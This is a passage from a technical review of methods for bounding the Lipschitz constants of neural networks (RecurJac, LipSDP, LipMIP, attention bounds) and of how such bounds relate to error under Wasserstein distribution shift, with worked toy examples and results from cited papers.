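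If each coordinate of the toy network's input is within 0.5 of 1, the units' inputs lie in [0.5, 1.5], [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5], so no unit can switch. The Jacobian is (1, 1) throughout, so K = √2. If each coordinate can instead be within 1.5 of 1, all three units can switch. The first entry of the Jacobian then lies between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 1, so K = √26. Both values of K are exact.

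Most of the difficulty is in step 3. Let q be the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit's activation, s the unit's slope and w a weight leading into it. The unit contributes qsw to an entry of the product. An older method, Fast-Lip, takes the worst case for q and s separately at each layer, and the errors multiply with depth. RecurJac uses the sign of q when it is known. If q is positive, the largest contribution comes from s = 1 when w is positive and s = 0 when w is negative, whatever the exact value of q. RecurJac can therefore fix s, merge the two weight matrices around it and repeat the calculation on a network with one layer fewer. Where q could have either sign, RecurJac also takes the worst case for q and s separately.

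For a CIFAR-10 network with nine hidden layers of up to 2,048 units, computing one bound took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for Fast-Lip. As the region grows, more units can switch, and the bound rises until it reaches a global bound.

Zhang and colleagues also give a practical way to use the average norm along a path instead of the maximum. They compute K for a series of balls of increasing radius around x. A shift of length R leaves the smaller balls one after another, so the output changes by at most the sum, over all the balls, of K times the increase in radius from the previous ball. In the toy network, this extends the bound of 6.5 from a single path to every shift of length 2 from (1, 1).

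Bound propagation becomes loose when units depend on each other. For example, the one-input network relu(x) − relu(−x − 1) has slope 1 above 0, slope 0 between −1 and 0, and slope 1 below −1. For x between −2 and 2, each unit can be active and contribute a slope of 1, so bound propagation adds the two and gives a bound of 2. The true maximum slope is 1 because the two units are never active together.

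### Tighter limits and splitting

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, replaced RecurJac's fixed limits with sloping ones. They work with the Clarke Jacobian, which includes the borders between linear regions. Suppose q lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and the unit can switch. RecurJac records only that qs is also between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues record that

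0.5q − 0.75 ≤ qs ≤ 0.5q + 0.75.

The gap between these limits is 1.5 instead of 3, and the limits still depend on q, a relationship that later steps can use. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of straight-line limits is tighter, and that their method reduces to RecurJac if the lines are flat.

They then use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each case and keeps the largest result. Each split fixes one undecided ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other, and the program keeps splitting the case with the loosest bound until time runs out. Other programs split the input region instead. In the one-input example, cutting the interval at −0.5 leaves only one unit able to switch in each half, and both halves give the correct limit of 1.

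Shi and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so their constants aren't comparable with spectral norms. On a network with 32 units per layer, the exact constant was 12.13. Their method gave an upper bound of 12.28 without splitting, and RecurJac gave 12.38. With 128 units per layer, their method reached a bound of 28.7 in one minute, while an exact solver had reached only 457 when they stopped it after 1,000 seconds. Their method also handled a six-layer convolutional network for small photographs in about 137 seconds per image, but the bound was still about 25,000.

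Bounds on individual entries of the Jacobian are sometimes more useful than a bound on its norm. Shi and colleagues used such bounds on a network that predicts income, and proved for 98 of 100 people that the score for a high income rises with hours worked. The proof covers the full range of hours in the data, with all other inputs held fixed.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the global constant by treating all the layers together. It uses the fact that when a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output change Δh has the same sign and is no larger, so Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the program looks for a number γ and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit such that

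γ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δh, with Δz = W₁Δx. For any real pair of inputs, the right-hand side is at least zero and W₂Δh is the output change. The output change is therefore at most √γ‖Δx‖.

The condition is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest γ is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. For the toy network the solution is γ = 26, with weights 5.2, 26 and 20.8, so LipSDP finds the exact global constant. For the one-input network LipSDP gives 2, twice the true value, because it doesn't use the constants added to the units' inputs and so doesn't rule out both units being active together, which never happens.

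The matrix has a row for every unit, so solvers become too slow for wide, deep networks. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the solver by using the fact that any γ and weights that satisfy the condition give a sound bound, even if they aren't the best ones. One such choice gives the product bound. Its weights are equal within each layer and come from the norms of the matrices up to that point. ECLipsE-Fast gives a better choice with one norm calculation per layer, carrying forward a matrix that records the effect of the earlier layers.

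Syed and Hu derived a family of further choices, including one that replaces the norm calculation with sums along the rows of a matrix. Each choice gives a valid bound, but it is hard to tell in advance which bound will be lowest, so a program can compute several and keep the lowest. For the toy network, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 5.55 and the version with row sums gives 5.52.

| Bound on the toy network's constant | Within 0.5 of (1, 1) | Within 1.5 of (1, 1) |
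|---|---|---|
| Norm at (1, 1) only | 1.41 | 1.41 (too low) |
| Product bound | 6 | 6 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| LipSDP | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| RecurJac | 1.41 | 5.10 |
| True constant | 1.41 | 5.10 |

In the smaller region, the local method, which takes little compute, gives a bound less than a third of LipSDP's. When few units can switch inside the region, restricting the bound to that region tightens it more than using a better global method does.

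### Exact computation

Jordan and Dimakis's program, LipMIP, turns the problem into a mixed-integer programme, which maximises a linear expression when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that can switch gets a variable a, equal to 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two linear constraints tie a to the sign of z:

z ≤ ua and z ≥ l(1 − a).

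The Jacobian contains products of the form y = aq, where q lies between known limits p and r. Four more constraints make y equal q when a = 1 and zero when a = 0:

pa ≤ y ≤ ra and q − r(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ q − p(1 − a).

The programme therefore describes both the network's output and its derivatives, and its constraints allow only activation patterns that occur in the region. In the one-input network, the first unit is active only when x ≥ 0 and the second only when x ≤ −1, so LipMIP rules out the pattern with both active and returns 1.

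A solver searches the patterns as a tree. At each branch, it quickly computes an upper bound by letting the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1, and it drops the branch if that bound is below the best value already found. Stopping the solver early still leaves a sound upper bound. LipMIP uses sums or maxima of absolute values instead of the spectral norm because they can be expressed with linear constraints.

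Jordan and Dimakis measured other methods' errors against the exact answers. The digit networks had three hidden layers of 20 units, and the region was a box around an image, with each pixel varying by up to 0.1. For the synthetic data, the region was the ten-dimensional unit cube. LipLP is LipMIP with every variable free to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Method | Sound? | Error, digits | Error, synthetic | Seconds, digits |
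|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | no | −42% | −33% | 0.33 |
| CLEVER | no | −37% | +28% | 20.6 |
| LipMIP | yes | 0 | 0 | 69.2 |
| LipLP | yes | +39% | +362% | 0.23 |
| Fast-Lip | yes | +63% | +388% | 0.002 |
| LipSDP | yes | +114% | +39% | 20.6 |
| SeqLip | no | +120% | +99% | 0.02 |
| Product bound | yes | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 |

Fast-Lip's error is about half of LipSDP's on the digits but ten times LipSDP's on the synthetic data, presumably because many more units can switch in the whole cube than in a small box. These networks have only 60 or 70 hidden units, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to scale to leading image classifiers.

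### Why exact computation is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This means that an efficient method for computing it would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The difficulty comes from choosing which units are active, because the best setting of one unit depends on all the others.

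A reduction from the maximum-cut problem shows this directly. The problem is to split the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups, and it is NP-hard. Give each point i a vector vᵢ with one coordinate per edge and one per point. For each edge, put +1 in the vector of one endpoint and −1 in the vector of the other, and put 1 in each point's own coordinate. Then build the network

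f(x) = Σᵢ [relu(vᵢ·x) + relu(−vᵢ·x)] = Σᵢ |vᵢ·x|.

Its gradient is the sum of the vectors vᵢ, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on x. Every combination of signs occurs for some x, because the vectors are linearly independent. The signs split the points into two groups. An edge between the groups adds 4 to the squared length of the gradient, an edge inside a group adds 0, and each point adds 1. With N points, the squared Lipschitz constant is therefore N plus 4 times the maximum cut. For a triangle, the best split cuts two edges, so the constant is √(3 + 4·2) = √11. An efficient way to compute Lipschitz constants could therefore be used to solve every maximum-cut problem efficiently.

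This network is convex, since it is a sum of absolute values. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that computing the Lipschitz constant of a convex ReLU network is hard, even with few inputs, although finding the network's minimum is easy.

Even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. Applying one more ReLU to the output of a one-hidden-layer network g that is zero at the origin gives a network that is constant exactly when g is never positive. Deciding whether g is ever positive is itself NP-hard. An approximation within a fixed factor would decide this, because it would have to return zero for a constant network and a positive number for any other.

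*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the number of inputs d is small. A network with ℓ layers of weights and n units per hidden layer has up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and a program can go through them one by one. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 10 inputs, that is about 10³⁰ regions. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth, no method can improve much on this exponent in the worst case, under the standard assumption that certain logic problems require exponential time.

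Approximating the Lipschitz constant can be hard even for a network with one input, if the network is deep. The function relu(2x) − 2·relu(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x runs from 0 to 1. Applying it D times produces 2^D straight pieces from 2D units. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses this kind of folding to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor below 22/21 for one-input networks.

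All these results are for the worst case. If only 20 units can switch within a small region, the network has at most about a million activation patterns there, however large the rest of it is.

### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use self-attention to combine information from a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words. Attention multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. Softmax converts the dot products of one token's query with all the keys into weights, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

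Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues explain this by noting that the known upper bounds grow with the input, but a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the true slope grows. The slope does grow in a small example with three scalar tokens, 0, s and −s, and all three weight matrices set to 1. The first token weights all three equally, so its output is 0. If it moves from 0 to a small number ε, the scores of the other two become εs and −εs. Attention weight shifts from −s to s, and the output rises to about ε(1 + 2s²)/3. The slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single constant covers all inputs.

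The square appears because s enters twice, once in the change of the weights and once in the distance between the values being averaged. Transformers usually rescale the tokens before attention, which limits s, but the rescaling has a steep slope for tokens with very small entries.

For inputs of limited size, attention does have a Lipschitz constant, and Luo and colleagues collect three upper bounds on it. The 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues grows with the square of both the input size and the number of tokens n. Castin and colleagues, also in 2024, reduced the dependence on n to about √n for inputs within a fixed distance of zero. In 2025, Yudin and colleagues added the Jacobian of softmax to the formula:

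‖W_V‖₂ (‖P‖₂ + 2‖x‖₂²‖A‖₂ maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖₂).

Here x is the matrix of tokens, P contains the attention weights, pᵢ is its row for token i, and A is W_QW_Kᵀ divided by the square root of the key length. The last factor is at most ½, and it is close to zero when nearly all of each token's attention weight is on one other token. For the three tokens with s = 10, the Jacobian's norm is about 67. Hu and colleagues' formula gives 4,800, Castin and colleagues' gives about 1,250, and Yudin and colleagues' gives about 134.

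The 2025 formula is the tightest here partly because it uses the attention weights at one input. Those weights change with the input, so getting a K for a region still requires finding the formula's largest value over that region.

The three formulas also cover only one attention layer. A transformer with 24 blocks usually has 48 residual modules, one for attention and one for a feedforward network in each block. Even if φ had a constant of 1 in every module, each module's bound would be 2, and the product of all 48 bounds would be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

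## How does a bound on single inputs become a bound on error under distribution shift?

A Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move between one training input and one shifted input. A distribution shift involves many of each, and it is often unclear which training input to compare with each shifted input. The usual solution is to pair them so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance, W₁.

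### Pairing the inputs

Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the shifted inputs. A coupling is a joint distribution of pairs (X, X′) in which X has distribution P and X′ has distribution Q. Writing E for an average, the definition is

W₁(P, Q) = the smallest value of E‖X − X′‖ over all couplings.

With its second input fixed at 1, the toy network is f(x) = 1 + relu(x) + 4·relu(x − 2), and its steepest slope is 5. Suppose half of the training inputs are at x = 1 and half at x = 2, while half of the shifted inputs are at 0 and half at 3. Pairing 1 with 0 and 2 with 3 gives an average distance of 1. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 0 gives 2, and any mixture of the two pairings gives an average in between. So W₁ = 1, although both sets of inputs have the same mean. With one-dimensional inputs, pairing them in sorted order always minimizes the average distance.

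The Lipschitz constant L_f applies to every pair, so averaging over the best coupling gives

E‖f(X′) − f(X)‖ ≤ L_f · W₁(P, Q).

In the example, the outputs change from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 8. The average absolute change is 3, which is within the bound of 5 × 1 = 5. The mean output rises by 2, from 2.5 to 4.5, because the two changes partly cancel. As with single inputs, L_f has to hold over a convex region, and this region must contain both distributions.

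Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality describes the same distance without any pairs:

W₁(P, Q) = the largest value of E_Q φ − E_P φ over all functions φ with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

Here E_P and E_Q are averages over P and Q. In the example, φ(x) = |x − 1.5| averages 0.5 on the training inputs and 1.5 on the shifted ones, a difference of 1. Any coupling gives an upper bound on W₁ and any such φ gives a lower bound, so if a coupling and a φ give the same number, that number is W₁.

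One half of the duality, the upper bound L·W₁, takes only a few lines to prove. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) averages the Lipschitz inequality over an arbitrary coupling, then chooses the coupling that gives the smallest bound. The other half implies that L and W₁ alone can't give a tighter bound, because some function with Lipschitz constant L attains L·W₁.

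A trained model can also reach this bound. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one parameter a, where the loss on a data value z is |1 − az|. All the training data are at z = 1, so training sets a = 1 and the training loss is zero. On shifted data, the average loss is the average of |1 − z|, which equals the W₁ distance between the shifted data and the training data.

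### From output change to error

The risk R of a network is its average loss ℓ(f(x), y), where y is the correct label. Suppose that for every label the loss changes by at most L_ℓ times the change in the output. For the absolute error |f(x) − y|, L_ℓ is 1. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is at most √2 with respect to the logits. If every shifted input has the same label as the training input it is paired with, then

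|R_Q − R_P| ≤ L_ℓ · L_f · W₁(P, Q).

The condition on labels requires them to move with the inputs along the same coupling that gives W₁. For example, the predictor f(x) = x is always right on training inputs 0 and 1 with labels 0 and 1. If a shift turns each input into the other but leaves its label unchanged, the set of inputs stays the same, so W₁ = 0, but the absolute error rises from 0 to 1. The condition fails because the coupling that gives W₁ leaves each input in place, while the labels moved with the swapped inputs.

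The safe version uses the average distance D that the inputs actually moved, which is 1 here. The smallest average distance over couplings that only pair inputs with equal labels also works. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance by setting the distance between differently labelled images to infinity. It is finite only if each class keeps its share of the data, so the bound doesn't cover a hospital with a higher proportion of sick patients than the training set.

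Accuracy needs a further step because it isn't a Lipschitz function of the output. A tiny change in two nearly equal logits can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But if the correct logit leads by at least m, the Lipschitz certificate still guarantees that the answer can't change unless the input moves at least m/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the gaps between logits. If inputs move a distance D on average, at most a fraction DK/m of them can move that far. The error rate after the shift is therefore at most DK/m plus the share of training inputs on which the correct logit leads by less than m. With the earlier certificate of 0.4, if inputs move 0.04 on average, at most 10% of them can move far enough to change an answer that had this lead.

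### What covariate shift leaves out

When the shift alters existing inputs, as a new camera or a noisier sensor does, each input keeps its original label. Researchers more often assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under that assumption, a shifted input's label depends on its new value, so it can differ from the original label.

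Error can rise under distribution shift even when the network's output stays the same, because the correct label can change. Suppose a network always outputs 0, the correct label is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 3, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. If all training inputs are at 0 and all shifted inputs are at 3, the error rises from 0 to 1. But the Jacobian is zero everywhere, so L_f = 0 and L_ℓ·L_f·W₁ = 0.

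Let g(x) be the loss at x, averaged over the labels that can occur there. Under covariate shift, R_P and R_Q are the averages of the same function g over P and Q, so by duality they differ by at most W₁ times the Lipschitz constant of g. This constant can exceed L_ℓ·L_f, because g changes with x both through the network's output and through the label probabilities.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, make this mistake in the version dated 6 February 2026. Their Lemma 3.8 assumes covariate shift, a Lipschitz loss and a Lipschitz network, and concludes that

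R_Q ≤ R_P + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f

whenever W₁ ≤ ρ. To compare g(x) with g(x′), the proof writes the difference as

E[ℓ(f(x), Y) − ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x].

The second term should be an average over the labels at x′, but the formula uses the labels at x for both terms. For the constant network the formula gives zero, although g(0) and g(3) differ by 1.

To meet the lemma's assumptions strictly, the training data should define the label rule at x = 3, so suppose 1% of the training inputs are there. The training error is then 0.01 and W₁ is 2.97. The lemma's bound on the error at x = 3 is 0.01 + 2.97 × 0 = 0.01, but the true error there is 1.

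Two of the paper's main theorems rely on the lemma, so they fail as well. A worked example near the end still holds, because its labels are carried along with the training inputs. Gokavarapu and colleagues also warn that a small W₁ doesn't guarantee a small change in risk, and give an example in which the label rule changes. They add that covariate shift rules such cases out. It does rule out their example, but the constant network's risk can still change a lot under a small W₁ when the label rule is fixed.

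### Adding a term for the labels

The lemma can be repaired by limiting how quickly the label probabilities change with the input. Suppose that, for any two inputs a distance s apart, the probability of any set of labels differs by at most Hs. For a loss between 0 and B, splitting the change in g into its two causes gives

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ (L_ℓ · L_f + B · H) · W₁(P, Q).

For the constant network, B = 1 and H = 1/3, so the bound is 1/3 × 3 = 1, which is exact. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes this kind of assumption in one of its proofs.

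H is a property of the data, so changing the network cannot reduce it. In classification, H can easily be large. If two images a distance 2 apart certainly belong to different classes, H is at least ½. At W₁ = 2, the label term alone then allows the error rate to rise from 0 to 100%.

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, avoid H by measuring the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. If the network has Lipschitz constant R and the loss has constant ρ in both the prediction and the label, they prove that the risk changes by at most

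ρ · √(R² + 1) · W_p,

where W_p for p ≥ 1 is a family of distances that includes W₁. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If a pair's inputs differ by a and its labels by b, the loss changes by at most ρ(Ra + b), which is at most ρ√(R² + 1) times √(a² + b²).

For the constant network, R is 0 and the points (0, 0) and (3, 1) are √10 apart, so the bound is 3.16. It is valid but about three times too large, because it counts the change in the input even though the output doesn't depend on the input. Keeping a and b separate gives 0 × 3 + 1 = 1. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) has separate terms for input shift and label differences, and only the input term contains the network's Lipschitz constant. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) makes a similar split for conformal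 prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Its two terms bound the gap between the actual probability and the chosen one.

All these bounds need information about the labels after the shift, which the user usually lacks. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists four earlier bounds based on Wasserstein distances and marks each as containing a term that can't be estimated. It also lists several impossibility results for learning from unlabelled shifted data, even under covariate shift. Without some assumption about the labels, a small Jacobian and a small W₁ are not enough to limit the error.

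### A test of the label term

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, works out the label term for inputs that drift gradually while the network stays fixed. The label rule also stays fixed. If an input moves in direction v, the expected loss changes at the rate

(average slope of the loss with respect to the output) · J(x)v + ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) ∇ₓp(y | x)·v dy.

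The first part is the effect of the changing output, and a small Jacobian makes it small. The second part, the effect of the changing label probabilities p(y | x), doesn't contain the Jacobian.

Landers then bounds how much the risk r(t) varies over a period of length T. Write X_t for the input at time t, Ẋ_t for its velocity, and γ_t for ‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖, the speed at which the output changes. Let β limit the average slope of the loss, and let q_t be the absolute value of the label part. Proposition 1 of the paper gives

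variance of r over time ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E[(βγ_t + q_t)²] dt.

The factor T/π² comes from a standard inequality that limits how much a quantity can vary over a period, given its squared rate of change. Setting q_t = 0 gives a Jacobian-only bound. This is Landers's main theorem on drift, and it requires the label part to be absent or controlled by the Jacobian.

Landers tested both versions of the bound on a synthetic problem with one input that moves from 0 to 2. The probability of label 1 at x is σ(1 + cx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so c controls how strongly the label depends on the input. The models were logistic classifiers trained with a penalty on the Jacobian in the direction of drift. There were 100 runs for each of five values of c. When c was 0, the penalty reduced the variance of the risk from 0.0092 to 0.00000006. In all 400 runs with c above 0, the variance exceeded the Jacobian-only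 bound but not the bound with q_t.

At c = 2, the variance averaged 0.0055, but the squared Jacobian in the drift direction averaged only 0.0012. The Jacobian-only bound, which includes the squared speed of 4 as a factor, is about 0.0005, less than a tenth of the actual variance.

A model with a constant output of 1 gives almost the same variance, about 0.0053. Its expected loss falls from 0.58 to 0.32 as label 1 becomes more likely, so the change that the Jacobian doesn't capture was probably an improvement. A model with a constant output of −1 also has a zero Jacobian, but its loss rises from 1.04 to 1.31, so a zero Jacobian doesn't determine whether the loss rises or falls.

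The Jacobian-only bound's 400 failures out of 400 confirm that the missing label term can dominate under pure covariate shift. They don't show how often the bound fails on real data, because the test was designed to make the label term matter and the penalty had already removed most of the other term. Landers could calculate q_t exactly because the label rule was known. For real data, estimating how the label probabilities change along the drift would again require labels.

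### The worst shift of a given size

Q is often unknown in advance. Distributionally robust optimisation therefore trains the model to do well on the worst distribution within a chosen distance r of the training distribution. In the rest of this section, labels stay attached to their inputs and ℓ(x) is the loss as a function of the input.

For a W₁ ball of radius r, the average loss can rise by at most r times the Lipschitz constant of ℓ. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt proved in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (2017) that this limit is exact for linear classifiers with common losses such as the logistic loss. Cranko, Shi and colleagues extended this to all convex losses in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020). For non-convex losses, including those of most neural networks, it is only an upper limit, and they bounded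 the gap using the difference between the loss and the largest convex function below it.

The bound can be exact because W₁ restricts only the average movement, so the worst-case shift can move a few inputs very far and leave the rest in place. Suppose that the toy network's output is itself the loss and that all training inputs are at x = 1, where the slope is 1. Moving a small fraction ε of them by r/ε gives an average movement of r, the most allowed. Almost all of that movement is on the steep part, so the average loss rises by 5r − 4ε, which approaches 5r as ε shrinks, even though the slope at the training inputs is only 1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the bound is exact whenever the loss continues to rise at its steepest rate far from the data, as it does here.

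Pixel values are bounded, so real images can't move arbitrarily far. But a W₁ ball still allows a few images to change completely, and the gradients at the training inputs give little information about how such large changes affect the network's output.

### The formula for small shifts

The distances W_p with p > 1 make long moves more expensive. W_p is the smallest value of (E‖X − X′‖^p)^(1/p) over all couplings, so W₂ limits the root-mean-square movement. In the extreme case, W_∞ limits the largest movement, so every input can move by up to r, as in an ordinary adversarial attack. With p > 1 and small r, the gradients at the training inputs do determine the worst case. The largest possible average loss is approximately

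E[ℓ] + r · (E‖∇ℓ‖^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose each input x moves a distance d(x) in the direction of its loss gradient. To first order, the average loss rises by E[‖∇ℓ(x)‖ d(x)], and the budget requires E[d(x)^p] ≤ r^p. By Hölder's inequality, the largest possible rise is the second term of the formula. It is reached when d(x) is proportional to ‖∇ℓ(x)‖^(q−1), so inputs with steeper gradients move further.

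For example, take two equally likely inputs with gradient norms 1 and 7, and r = 0.1. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the formula uses the average norm, 4. Both inputs move by 0.1 and the average loss rises by 0.4. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the formula uses the root-mean-square norm, 5. The inputs move by 0.02 and 0.14, and the average loss rises by 0.5.

Gao and colleagues derived a gradient-norm penalty of this form for smooth losses. Bai and colleagues take their version from *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020). *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the expansion to higher orders.

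The formula is a first-order approximation, so it has the same weakness as the estimate f(x) + J(x)δ. If the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz with constant M and p ≥ 2, the average remainder is at most Mr²/2, and adding this to the formula gives a true upper bound. ReLU networks usually have no finite M, so this correction isn't available for them.

### What happened when Bai and colleagues applied it

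Bai and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. They used 60 networks trained against changes to individual colour values and 20 trained against changes measured by Euclidean distance.

They first turned the formula into an attack that repeatedly moves each image up the gradient of the loss by the distance the formula gives, while keeping the total within the budget. The table compares average accuracy under a standard attack, which can move every image by up to the same maximum distance, with average accuracy under their W₂ attack, which divides a budget of the same size among the images.

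| Measure of distance | Budget | Same limit for every image | Shared budget (W₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a colour value | 8/255 | 57.7% | 45.5% |
| Euclidean distance | 1/2 | 75.8% | 61.7% |

A shared budget does more damage because the attack can make small changes to images that are easy to push over a class boundary and larger changes to the others. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 59.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 29.7% for another, so resistance to attacks on single images is only a rough guide to resistance to shifts of a whole distribution.

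The attack's strength also depended heavily on the choice of loss. With one common attack loss, the W₂ attack at 8/255 left accuracy at 79.0%, much higher than under the standard attack, which should be weaker. Bai and colleagues fixed this with a loss that is constant on misclassified images, so the attack uses none of its budget on them.

They also used the formula to estimate accuracy without running a full attack. Let V be the average loss on all images, W the average loss on misclassified images, and G the gradient term (E‖∇ℓ‖^q)^(1/q). Their estimate of the share of the original accuracy that survives the worst shift of size r is

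(W − V − rG) / (W − V).

If an image that becomes misclassified takes on a loss typical of misclassified images, a limited rise in the average loss can account for only a limited number of new errors. For example, if V = 0.5, W = 2.5 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.5, the network keeps 1.5/2, or 75%, of its accuracy. The argument assumes that r is small and that the shift hardly changes the distribution of images within the correctly classified group or within the misclassified group.

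For 100 images and the largest type of network, the calculation took 1.46 seconds, including a matching upper limit from a one-step attack, while the standard attack took 2,369 seconds. Bai and colleagues report that the estimates are reliable for small budgets.

A change of 8/255 is still barely visible, but at that size the supposed lower limit was higher than the accuracy measured under attack for some of the networks, which is impossible for a true lower limit. Bai and colleagues explain that for most networks 8/255 is outside the range where the loss is nearly linear, so the formula underestimates the worst loss. They call the limits "certified" in their introduction, but acknowledge at the end that the results are asymptotic and that users might apply them to shifts that are too large. The estimates are useful for comparing networks quickly, but they don't certify accuracy at any particular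 budget.

### Why W₁ is hard to measure

All of these bounds depend on the distance between the two distributions, which normally has to be estimated from samples. In one dimension, sorting the samples gives a good estimate, but in many dimensions the estimate is far too high unless the number of samples is enormous.

Two samples of 1,000 points each, drawn from the same standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions, have a large W₁ between them even though the true W₁ is zero. Two random points in this space are typically about 11.8 apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 points is typically about 9 away. W₁ is computed by matching every point to points in the other sample, so the W₁ between the samples is at least about 9. A real shift that moved the mean by 1 would be hard to detect against this baseline. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* tests its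 estimator on normal distributions in 70 dimensions because the true W₁ equals the distance between the means when only the means differ.

The error shrinks slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. Li and colleagues quote a rate of n^(−1/d) in d > 2 dimensions, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Fournier and Guillin, so halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples. Bai and colleagues use the same rate to extend their results to unseen data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and 50,000^(−1/3072) is 0.996, so at this rate the full training set of 50,000 images reduces the error by less than half a percent compared with a single image. Natural images probably lie close to a set with far fewer dimensions, which would make the error shrink faster. But even with 20 dimensions, halving the error would take about a million times as many images.

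Estimating a fixed network's average loss on the training distribution from n samples doesn't require W₁, and the error of that estimate shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Li and colleagues use this to remove the n^(−1/d) rate from their guarantees for models trained on one distribution and used on another. Their bound for ordinary training still contains L times the W₁ distance between the two distributions, so computing the bound requires a value for that distance.

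*TRACE* (2026), a method for explaining changes in risk under covariate shift, estimates both unknown quantities. It replaces W₁ with a faster approximate transport cost, and the Lipschitz constant with a high quantile of the gradient norms on held-out examples. Each replacement can be smaller than the true value, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the change in risk, though it can help diagnose a shift.

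A much better way to get a value for W₁ is to use what is known about the cause of the shift. Suppose a new camera raises every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no value is cut off at 1. Each image then moves by 0.01 × √3072 = 0.55, so pairing each image with its shifted version shows that W₁ is at most 0.55. By duality, W₁ is also at least the distance between the means of the two distributions, which is 0.55, so it is exactly 0.55. This calculation needs no sampling, and each image keeps its label. Few people would notice the change, which is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, but a distance of 0.55 is about four times the radius of 36/255 that Entesari and colleagues certified for half of their test images.

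## How loose are the bounds for trained networks?

For a trained network, the bound K‖δ‖ is usually far above the true change in output. Part of the gap arises because the computed K overestimates the Lipschitz constant, and better algorithms can reduce this error. The rest would remain even with the exact constant, because that constant is the slope in the worst direction at the steepest point of the region, and few shifts follow that direction for their whole length.

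### Multiplying the layers

The product bound causes the largest errors in K. Suppose one layer is diag(10, 0.1) and the next is diag(0.1, 10). The second layer undoes the first, so together they have norm 1. But each layer has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. With k such pairs, the true norm is still 1 and the product bound is 100^k. ReLUs between the layers don't raise the true norm, because each one either keeps a coordinate or replaces it with zero.

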